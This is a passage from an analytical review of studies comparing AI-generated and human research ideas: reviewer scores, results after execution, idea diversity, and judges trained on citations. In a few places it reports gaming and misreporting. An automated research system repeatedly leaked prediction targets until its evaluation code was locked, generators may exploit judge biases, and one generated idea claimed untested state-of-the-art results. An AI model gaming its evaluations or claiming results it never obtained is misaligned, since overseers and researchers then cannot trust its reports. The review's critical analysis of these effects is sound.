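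Si and colleagues had tested the ranker on about 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. They rewrote the papers as proposals and showed Claude pairs, one from an accepted paper and one from a rejected paper. Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. Si also chose 49 of the generator's proposals by hand to check the tournament's results. Only 17 of them were among the 49 selected through the tournament.

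### Matching topics and writing style

Reviewers might have preferred one group's proposals because of their subjects or their prose. To match the subjects, each human writer picked one of the seven topics and the generator produced a proposal on the same topic. People and model received the same instructions and template, which had sections for a problem, a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan.

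A language model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But the AI proposals were about 30% longer on average, which may have made them look more thorough.

### What reviewers preferred before execution

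The reviewers wrote 298 reviews and spent about half an hour on each. They scored proposals from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas ranked by Claude | AI ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues analysed the scores in three ways, counting each review, each proposal or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant in all three analyses. They also led in excitement, but for the ideas Claude had ranked, that lead was not significant when each proposal counted as one data point. The differences in feasibility could have been due to chance. Yang and Hashimoto had expected no difference between people and AI, while Si had expected the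 AI ideas to score higher.

Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with their scores for feasibility (0.10). A proposal could therefore score well even if the reviewer doubted that anyone could carry it out.

The study compared the best of a large pool of AI ideas with human ideas that were fairly ordinary by their writers' own standards. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea specifically for the study, within a ten-day limit, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

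Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, questioned whether the AI ideas were new. They asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written research documents, most of them fresh proposals from the Stanford generator. The experts judged that 24% had taken all or much of their method from earlier work without credit, and the researchers behind that work confirmed this. The flagged documents included two of the four AI proposals that the Stanford group had published as examples. The generator's own check for overlap with existing papers had removed only about 1% of proposals. These results show that a reviewer's novelty score depends partly on which papers the reviewer has read. Gupta and Pruthi didn't search human proposals in the same way, so we can't conclude from their study that people borrow less.

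Reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers in half, used one half to identify the top and bottom quarters of the proposals, and checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% at one major conference and 71.9% at ICLR 2024, where reviewers see finished papers.

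Language models did no better. Claude's pairwise ranker agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, and the other model judges scored between 43.3% and 51.7%. The ranker had done much better on the rewritten conference papers, but those described work that people had finished and refined. Some of them may also have been in Claude's training data.

### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

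In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out proposals from the first study. Participants named their preferred topics and received a random proposal on one of them, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and produce a four-page paper. Of the 66 people who joined, 43 finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ideas. They spent an average of 103 hours each (94 on AI ideas and 113 on human ones). Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews.

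| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points on all four measures. The human ideas' overall score fell by 0.6 points, and their other three scores barely changed. Si and colleagues call this drop the ideation–execution gap, and it was significantly larger for the AI ideas on every measure.

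After execution, the human ideas scored higher on all four measures, but the differences could be due to chance when each project counts once. If every review counts separately, the differences in excitement, effectiveness and overall score are statistically significant, but several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it is only weak evidence that they were worse.

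Part of the fall is probably due to luck. In the full 2024 set, the average score for expected effectiveness was about 5.5 for AI ideas and 5.1 for human ones. The AI ideas that people carried out had averaged 6.0, and the human ones 4.8. An unusually high score is often partly due to lenient reviewers, so it tends to fall when other people review the same work. Measured from the full-set averages, the AI ideas fell by about 1.4 points and the human ideas by 0.3. The difference between the two falls is then about 1.1 points instead of 1.8, which is still large.

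### Whether the executors changed the ideas

The AI ideas might also have lost points because the people who executed them made them worse. Si and colleagues did not allow changes to the core method, and they reviewed every other change. Executors made an average of 2.9 changes to human ideas and 3.1 to AI ideas, mostly to datasets, models, measurements and the wording of prompts. One executor removed a dataset because it did not exist. The group stopped one project because its proposal was so vague that the executor had to invent the method.

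The reviewers also compared each paper with the original plan. They rated faithfulness to the plan at 6.5 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.4 for AI ideas, where 6 means that the core idea is intact but the experiments differ noticeably. They gave both groups the same average score for code quality.

To save time and money, the executors replaced human evaluation with automatic scoring in six ideas, all of them AI-generated. One proposal on cultural role-play had planned to recruit native speakers of several languages, which was a major reason for its high excitement score. After the executor dropped the plan, a reviewer criticised the paper for having no human evaluation. But these changes don't explain the gap, because the average fall in the overall score was 1.98 points with the six ideas included and 2.01 without them.

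### Why results change reviewers' minds

Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine its results, and many in the 2024 study assumed the results would be good. One wrote that a proposal would deserve acceptance at any conference "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", while admitting that the method might not work at all. After the ideas were executed, almost every reviewer discussed how well the method had performed. One found that an AI-generated idea for making chatbots more empathetic hardly improved on simply asking the chatbot to be empathetic.

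Reviewers of the finished projects also noticed problems that are easy to miss in a plan. They complained that a method was expensive to run, or that the researchers had compared it only with weak alternatives or used different measurements from earlier work.

Reviewers seem to have cared about effectiveness both before and after execution, since its correlation with the overall score was 0.64 before and 0.65 after. Before execution, they had to guess how effective each idea would be, and they guessed too high for the AI ideas.

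Proposal scores also barely predicted which ideas from the same source would score well after execution. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For the excitement scores of AI ideas it was −0.32, although with 24 projects the true value could easily be zero. If these figures are typical, funding the AI proposals that reviewers score highest would work about as well as choosing among them at random.

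### The limits of the two studies

With 43 projects, the follow-up could detect a large difference in how far scores fell, but not a modest difference in final quality. Both studies covered only NLP research on prompting. Si and colleagues expect their method to work in other fields but say the conclusions might differ there. Prompting ideas are unusually quick to test, and a reviewer can judge most of them by whether they beat existing methods. The studies provide little evidence about theories, or about projects that take years to prove useful.

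The rule against changing the method made the comparison fair but the research less realistic. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with, because researchers revise it as results come in. The follow-up therefore tested first drafts of ideas. A weak proposal may still lead to a good project, and the study could not measure how often this happens.

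To answer the complaint that the human ideas were mediocre, the Stanford group planned to compare AI ideas with papers accepted at a leading NLP conference, and stored AI ideas on the same topics before the conference announced its choices. It ran the execution study to address doubts about judging proposals. The remaining limit is that the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is far behind the systems of late 2026, so the size of its gap describes only that model.

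### Predicting results without running the experiment

At about 100 hours per idea, carrying out all 200 distinct proposals on one topic would take 20,000 hours. A model that could predict the results would save most of that work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of methods compared in the same published paper and asked models which method had done better on more benchmarks. Models not trained for this task did no better than guessing. After training on 6,000 older pairs, a version of GPT-4.1 that could also search for related papers was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

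On 45 pairs from NLP, this system was right 64.4% of the time and a majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, a difference of only seven pairs. On 35 unpublished ideas from the Stanford execution project, the system's accuracy was 63.6%. This sample is small, but the test is more relevant because published pairs usually include a method that somebody thought good enough to publish. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to much smaller models, using 11,488 pairs labelled by benchmark results.

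These forecasts are about which idea will score higher on chosen benchmarks. An idea can score higher on all of them and still be a minor change that nobody needs.

### HindSight and the literature of the next 30 months

Later publications offer another way to score an idea without carrying it out. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had a model propose ideas as if it were June 2023 and checked whether they resembled papers from the following 30 months. A program compared each idea with the titles and abstracts of 27,589 papers and kept up to 20 close matches. Each matching paper p then received the score

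h(p) = 0.6 × c(p) + 0.4 × v(p),

where c(p) is its citation count, rescaled so that the most cited paper gets 1 and the least cited gets 0, and v(p) is 1 if it appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea's score is the highest h(p) among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

Jiang compared 100 ideas from a generator that could look up earlier papers with 100 from the same model without that access. The ideas from the generator with access had an average HindSight score of 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the others. A judge model gave the two sets nearly the same overall ratings, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas based on earlier papers, those that the judge rated as more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (a rank correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound new.

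That may be true, but the formula itself produces part of the result. An idea unlike anything published scores 0 whether it is empty or far ahead of its time. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity, and acknowledges that a good idea may take longer than 30 months to appear. The score is also close to a yes-or-no measure. A few papers collect most of the citations, so c(p) is close to 0 for a typical paper, and most of an idea's score comes from the 0.4 for a leading conference. The median score of the ideas based on earlier papers was 0.403.

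The split in time is also flawed because the model's training data ran to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict. The model may therefore have been trained on some of the papers its ideas later matched, though Jiang describes these months as a safety margin. One of the showcase matches, an image-generation method called IP-Adapter, appeared in August 2023. Both sets of ideas came from the same model, so this leak alone may not explain the difference between them.

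HindSight is most useful for testing whether a generator can anticipate where a field is going. It can show that somebody published something similar to an idea, but not that the idea works.

### Execution by software, and whether newer models narrow the gap

The Stanford group had tried to automate execution in 2024, but its agent often skipped or altered steps, which made the results misleading. Newer models made the approach practical. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a model proposes ideas, writes the code and runs the experiments. The first task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems more accurately, and the second was to train another small model to a set standard in less time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced working experiments for 84% of its ideas on the first task and 90% on the second.

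Most of the ideas still did not help. On the mathematics task, the standard method reached 48.0% accuracy. Ideas that changed the method, rather than just its settings, averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on the model that proposed them. But the system could test hundreds of ideas and build on the most successful ones, and its best result was 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student in a Stanford graduate course achieved. On the speed task, it cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

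A poor average matters much less when a failed idea takes some computing time instead of 100 hours of a researcher's work. However, the test doesn't show whether an improvement carries over to larger models or other data, and Si and colleagues left novelty and interestingness out of the score. They also had to lock the evaluation code, because early versions of the system had repeatedly found ways to give a model access to the text it was supposed to predict.

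Si and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, by rewarding it according to how well its ideas performed. This improved its average idea but not its best ones. On the speed task, two simple ideas made up 51 of its 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 of 128 near the end. Ideas that failed to run earned no reward, so the model learned to propose changes that reliably ran.

Newer models have clearly made it easier to find out which ideas work. None of this later work repeats the randomised comparison with human ideas, so we do not know whether the newer models' proposals are also less overrated. The student and speed contests compare the best AI result with the best human one, so they provide little evidence about typical proposals.

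Indirect evidence suggests that a gap remains. Li and Chen gave a judge model 26 pairs, each containing a version of an idea that its authors had carried out and a rewrite by a language model. With the results removed, the judge preferred the authors' version in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 10, and gave inconsistent answers in 3. Nobody has tested the rewrites, so some of those 10 choices may be right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from six models with published papers and finds that the proposals fall short mainly in execution, especially when they have no counterpart in human research. Published papers have already survived execution and review, so we should expect any untested proposal, including a human one, to fall somewhat short of them.

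## Comparing what models propose with what research communities pursue

The Stanford reviewers scored one idea at a time, which can show whether an idea is good but not whether a model keeps proposing the same one.

Suppose a laboratory asks a model for ten proposals, and reviewers give each one 7 out of 10. Eight are the same plan in different words, and the other two differ from it and from each other. The average score is 7, as it would be for ten different plans, but the laboratory has only three plans to choose from. If each plan has an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 66% with three plans and 97% with ten.

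*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measures repetition with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set effectively contains. For a set made up of groups of identical ideas, where group k has share pₖ, the score is exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ). The laboratory's shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 1.9, whereas ten different ideas would score 10.

A model can repeat ideas even when it writes for a small group of researchers. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku wrote one research direction for each of 24 researchers, and 4 of the 24 directions shared an idea with another direction. Assigning directions at random would not be a good remedy, because directions suited their intended researchers much better than they suited the others.

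At a larger scale, models' ideas were also somewhat less varied than human papers. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 12 fields with five models and measured the average distance in meaning between ideas in the same research area. It was 0.554 for the models' ideas and 0.599 for human papers, and the models' ideas were closer together in every field except mathematics. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart, so using several models adds only a little variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar result for general brainstorming, where better prompts made single ideas more novel but different models' ideas still resembled each other.

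### How to score agreement with a community

*IdeaTaste* compares whole sets of proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. It covers four areas: systems for running machine-learning models efficiently, code generation, world models (learned models of an environment, used for planning) and automated research. For each area, it uses two separate collections, the literature up to the end of 2025 and the papers from January to August 2026. The newer collections contain between 1,136 and 5,188 papers each.

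Agents built on six models searched the older literature and wrote proposals. They were given no direction, a topic, a list of the area's most common tasks and methods, or a topic and access to other agents' earlier proposals. Each combination of model, area and set-up produced 300 proposals, and larger runs brought the total to more than 90,000. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but none of the leading companies' strongest models.

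Citation matching starts from the overlap between two reference lists, which is the number of works that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. If a paper cites 20 works, a proposal cites 15, and they share 5, the overlap is 5/30, or 0.17. Let a be the average overlap between each proposal and its closest human paper, and b the average overlap between each human paper and its closest proposal. The score is 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either average is low, so a model cannot score well by imitating only a small part of the field.

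To match ideas, a language model summarises every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A program finds the five proposals most similar to each human paper, and a judge model decides whether any of them agrees with the paper on each heading. Headings on which agreement is rarer get more weight. Each heading's weight is −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that agree with another 2026 paper on that heading. The score is the weighted share of the human papers' headings that at least one proposal matches.

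The table shows how this works for machine-learning systems. The two models had assigned topics and access to other agents' proposals.

| Heading | Weight | Papers matched by another 2026 paper | Papers matched by Llama 4 Scout | Papers matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 1.8 | 28.3% | 12.1% | 1.0% |
| Motivation | 1.2 | 42.6% | 23.5% | 2.0% |
| Approach | 4.6 | 4.0% | 1.3% | 0.06% |
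| Research plan | 3.8 | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0.02% |

Approach and plan make up nearly three quarters of the overall idea score, while the type of contribution has almost no weight. Even human papers rarely match on approach or plan, and their overall idea score against one another, the "human level" for ideas, is only 13.6% in this area. Averaged over all areas and set-ups, the models reached about 26% of the human level for citations and 18% for ideas.

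The human level is a useful reference point but not a fair comparison. Human authors could read each other's work during 2026, while the agents could not. Each human paper also had thousands of others to match, compared with 300 proposals, but producing as many proposals as there were papers raised the scores only slightly.

### Same problem, different approach

No set of model proposals was as diverse in its ideas as the human papers, although one model, K2 Horizon, came very close in machine-learning systems (84.6% against 85.0%). Reading too little did not cause this shortfall, since four of the six models cited up to three times as diversely as the human community when they had an assigned topic.

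The models also covered most of the community's subjects. In automated research, DeepSeek's proposals missed tasks that made up only 5.5% of the human papers' task labels and methods that made up 8.9% of their method labels. But the proposals missed about half of the human papers' combinations of task and method.

One of the 2026 papers concerns models made of many specialised parts, called experts, which do not all fit in a device's fast memory. It retrains the component that chooses the experts so that it reuses recent ones more often. One AI proposal for the same problem leaves the model unchanged and predicts from the prompt which experts to load. Another proposal from the same AI model retrains that component, as the paper does. *IdeaTaste* counts only the second proposal as a match on approach, but the comparison does not show that the first would work less well.

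Agreement with human ideas is also a poor guide to quality when comparing models. The two models from 2025 reached 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four from 2026 reached 14%, even though the newer ones might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got by far the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. This may be because vague proposals are easier to match.

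### How experts rated the unmatched ideas

Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which were which. Half of the documents in each group had a match in the other group. Each document received two reviews. The scores below range from 0 to 100.

| Average score | Matched papers | Matched proposals | Unmatched papers | Unmatched proposals |
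|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 50.0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 37.9 |
| Soundness | 50.0 | 40.6 | 49.7 | 36.5 |
| Feasibility | 74.5 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 69.0 | 54.2 | 72.4 | 46.6 |

The gap in expected success between papers and proposals is 15 points for matched documents and 26 for unmatched ones. *IdeaTaste* concludes that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. It also checks whether these proposals repeat old work, and finds that in automated research, DeepSeek's proposals overlapped with the earlier literature less than the human papers did.

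The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Reviewers saw each document's abstract, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports results, which makes success look more likely. Comparing only the two groups of proposals avoids this problem, and the differences between them are small. Unmatched proposals scored 7.6 points lower on expected success, about a third of one step on the reviewers' five-step scale, and only 1.3 points lower overall. With 48 proposals in each group, differences of this size could be due to chance. The rest of the wider gap comes from the unmatched papers, which scored higher than the matched ones.

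Reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so any prejudice against AI work could have affected the scores. They may have favoured familiar ideas as well. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas that were based on their own papers. They preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new.

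An average can also hide the few good ideas that someone looking for neglected questions wants to find. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal from Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall rating of 75 and thought it was a human paper. An unmatched human paper got 25 from a reviewer who thought it was AI-generated.

### A preference for building bridges

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, asked what kinds of ideas models propose. They took 11,683 published papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*, and identified a handful of earlier works that had probably inspired each one. Nine models read the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, which was also one of the nine, then classified the human and AI ideas in two ways:

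- The opportunity is the reason the work is needed. It can be a puzzle, a missing explanation, an overly narrow scope, missing evidence, separate lines of work that need a bridge, a risk of failure, or a shortage of resources.
- The method is how the work responds. It can combine earlier work, extend its scope, make it more robust, derive formal results, measure something, build something, or search for a better solution.

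| Share of ideas | Human papers | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging, all papers | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Combining, all papers | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Bridging, machine learning | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| Bridging, *Nature Communications* | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% |

Even in the closest model's output, 35% of the ideas would have needed a different label to match the human mix of opportunities. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the ideas from two of the models and 2.4% of the human ones. "Replace" was the main verb in 0.9% of those models' ideas and 9.1% of the human ones. People more often changed one specific part of an existing method.

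Longer reasoning increased the preference for bridging. The small model Qwen3-8B proposed bridges 71.1% of the time with its thinking mode on and 49.7% with it off. Giving models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts also increased bridging.

The task probably encouraged some of this. The main prompt described the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas", although more neutral wording made little difference. A bigger problem is that the models received a small set of papers and had to produce one idea from it, so connecting the papers was an obvious response. The human authors had not started from that set and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, they also had failed experiments, colleagues and long-term plans to draw on.

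The study does not test whether bridging ideas are worse. The judge model rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific than the human ones and less formulaic, yet they still leaned heavily towards bridges. Some bridges may be valuable because researchers in separate fields rarely read each other's work. But if a model proposes a bridge about half the time, whatever papers it reads, this probably reflects a general tendency, so any one bridge is weak evidence that the model has identified a neglected connection.

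### Choosing a project's next step

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested eight models on choosing between two research directions, which is easier than inventing one. They gave each model the goal and main results of a machine-learning paper and two possible next steps, one recommended by the paper's authors and the other taken from the future-work section of a similar paper. The test used 80 such pairs from 19 papers, and each model saw every pair in both orders.

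A model that picked the authors' step in both orders counted as aligned with them. Picking the alternative in both orders counted as stable divergence, and an answer that changed with the order counted as an unstable choice.

| Model | Author alignment | Stable divergence | Unstable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
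| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Random choice | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

With only 80 pairs, each alignment figure could be off by about 11 points, so most of the ranking is uncertain. A choice that changes with the order of the options is a clear weakness, because the order has no bearing on which is better. Consistently choosing the alternative over the authors' step is harder to interpret. Other researchers did recommend the alternative, although for a different project, and Trehan and Chopra say it could be the better direction. In a small pilot, people chose the authors' step in only 61% of 95 answers.

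Seven of the models were shown the pairs on which they had stably diverged again, and asked to predict which step the authors chose. A model that could identify the authors' step but had chosen the alternative anyway should switch. The models switched in 7% of cases and kept the alternative in 73%, so most of the divergence does not look like informed disagreement. GPT-5.2 Pro was a partial exception, switching in 5 of 24 cases. Failing to predict the authors' choice does not make a model's own choice wrong.

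### Looking for neglected questions on purpose

The most direct way to tell weak ideas from neglected ones would be to do the research described in a random sample of matched and unmatched proposals, as the Stanford group did with human and AI ideas. None of these three studies did this. Comparing proposals with later papers is a poor substitute because, like HindSight, it penalises good ideas that nobody has taken up. Tang and Yang's result has the same weakness. They found that AI ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's most common keywords, compared with 36.5% for human follow-up papers.

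Artiles and colleagues tried to separate an idea's plausibility from its popularity. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring building blocks. One model scored how well a combination of blocks fitted together (coherence), and another scored how close it was to authors' past work (availability). The system then ranked all 3.35 million combinations of three blocks, favouring those with high coherence and low availability.

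To test the scores, the researchers rebuilt the system using only pre-2025 data. When it selected less than 1% of the possible combinations, it found those that appeared in 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly novel combinations, giving more weight to low availability raised the rate to 3.24 times chance. So researchers soon take up some ideas that are far from a community's habits, though this doesn't show that the ideas worked.

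In blind ratings, people scored the ideas chosen this way as highly on average as those from the best ordinary language-model method, and as a set the ideas were more varied. The comparison did not include human papers, but it suggests that a model can move away from what researchers usually do without its ideas getting worse, as long as something checks whether the parts of each idea fit together.

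## Training models on citations and journal decisions

Citations and journals' decisions to accept or reject manuscripts are records of what research communities valued. These records already cover millions of papers, so several groups have used them to train judge models, and two of those groups have then used the judges' scores to train idea generators.

### A judge that learned from 720,341 pairs

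In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback. They define a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over all future years. Because future citations can't be counted, they base the training labels on the citations each paper has received so far.

They took 2.1 million papers published by the end of 2024 and paired papers that were in the same subcategory, such as number theory or computer vision, and had similar publication dates. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but papers with 100 and 75 would not. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

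The judge reads both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. During training it writes eight answers for each pair, and answer i earns

rᵢ = 1 if it names the more cited paper, and 0 otherwise.

The training program then compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).

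If six of the eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original version. The reward depends only on the final choice, so a right answer reached for bad reasons gets the same reward as one reached for good reasons.

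The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps, of at least 32 citations and at least 50% of the higher count. Each model judged every pair in both orders and scored only if it was right both times, so independent guesses would succeed 25% of the time. Other tests used papers from 2025, reviewers' scores at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and a measure of attention in news, social media and policy documents.

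| Model | Main test | Papers from 2025 | ICLR scores | Public attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, before training | 58.1% | 64.7% | 65.3% | 70.5% |
| The same model, after training | 77.3% | 80.9% | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, before training | 69.7% | 71.7% | 76.8% | 78.1% |
| The same model, after training | 82.7% | 83.1% | 88.5% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, not trained for the task | 81.6% | | | |

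The trained 30-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-5.4 by 11 pairs in 1,000, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science (87.5% to 83.5%), and the trained judge was ahead in physics (81.2% to 77.4%), where most of its training pairs came from. Training therefore brought a fairly small open model up to the level of a much stronger general one.

The scoring rule also makes some of the gains look larger than they are. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. Its starting score, far below 25%, suggests that its answers depended mainly on the order of the papers, so much of its gain probably came from learning to answer consistently. The same may be true of some of the larger models' gains.

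The judge also improved on papers it could not have memorized. On 194 pairs published after the Qwen3 models' release, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. But Tong and colleagues counted the citations of the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the oldest were about 19 months old. The test therefore shows that the judge can predict early citations, which may differ from long-term impact.

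Some of what the judge learned carried over to other fields. After training only on computer science, the 30-billion-parameter model improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. In biology, which was absent from the main training data, full training improved the judge from 65.0% to 70.6%, but that is only nine more correct pairs out of 160.

### Ideas that compete in a round-robin

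Tong and colleagues next used the 4-billion-parameter judge as a reward model. The idea generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a group of G follow-up ideas, each in the form of a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with every other, and an idea's reward is its win rate:

rᵢ = (number of other ideas that idea i beats)/(G − 1).

For example, a group of four ideas, A to D, requires six comparisons. If B beats C and D but loses to A, its reward is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. If A also beats C and D, and C beats D, the other rewards are 1 for A, 0.33 for C and 0 for D. The four rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so B's advantage is (0.67 − 0.5)/0.37, or about 0.45.

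The mean reward is always 0.5 because every comparison has exactly one winner, so four excellent ideas earn the same total as four terrible ones. The reward trains the generator toward whichever of its own ideas the judge prefers, but it doesn't measure whether any of them is good enough to pursue.

For the evaluation, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which of two ideas would get more citations. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator beat its original version on 81.5% of 200 starting papers from the same months as its training papers, and on 83.0% of 200 later ones. Against ideas written by the three voting models, training raised the generator's average win rate from 30.3% to 54.2%.

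The citation labels helped, but Tong and colleagues got most of the improvement with a judge that had never been trained on them. In a control experiment, they trained the generator with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model as the judge, and it still beat its original version 73.0% of the time on the earlier papers and 70.5% on the later ones. Those margins above 50% are about 73% and 62% as large as the ones the citation-trained judge produced. The generator may have learned partly to write proposals that language models rate highly.

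The voters also answered the same prompt the judge had answered in training. Tong and colleagues defend the vote by showing that it picks the more cited of two published papers 84.4% of the time. But published abstracts usually report results, which new ideas lack. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the generated ideas. In the Stanford experiment, even expert reviewers' scores for AI proposals barely predicted the proposals' scores after execution, so votes by language models are weak evidence that the ideas would work.

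### A guard against circular evaluation

A generator trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit any consistent bias in the judge, and the same judge will then give it higher scores. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) took more precautions against this. They had a language model extract a research goal and an idea, without the results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers. They then sorted the papers into five classes by average citations per year, from less than about 0.3 to 40 or more. A paper with 60 citations after six years averages 10 a year, which puts it in the middle class.

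Half of the papers went into training and testing the judge, and the other half into training and testing the generator. This split kept the judge from scoring an idea highly just because it had been trained on the citation count of the paper the generator learned the idea from. The judge predicted the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. Its prediction was within one class of the right one 90.6% of the time. The generator's reward rose in equal steps from 0 for an idea the judge placed in the lowest class to 5 for one it placed in the highest.

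Kale and colleagues evaluated the generator by giving three other models a research goal, a generated idea and the published idea for that goal, then asking whether the generated idea was impactful relative to the published one. The majority answer was yes for 30.7% of ideas from the original generator and 51.7% after reinforcement learning. A second score, which gave more credit when the published idea came from a highly cited paper, also rose.

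These precautions remove some of the circularity, and all three evaluators preferred the trained generator. But GPT-4.1 approved 81.8% of its ideas, while GPT-5.1 approved only 19.9%. The third evaluator, GPT-4o, had identified the right citation class only 23.9% of the time in the earlier test, so its approval is weak evidence of future citations. One example idea, for detecting fake faces, also included the claim that the method achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had tested it. An evaluator that accepted this claim would have rewarded an invented result. The original generator's idea for the same goal included no such claim.

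Kale and colleagues criticise Tong and colleagues for pairing papers with different goals, because a judge can then often be right just by picking the paper on the more popular topic. Kale and colleagues' generator avoids part of this problem, since all the ideas in a group address the same goal. But each paper supplied only one idea for its goal, so their judge still had to learn from papers with different goals, which they did not match by subfield.

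### Learning from where papers appeared

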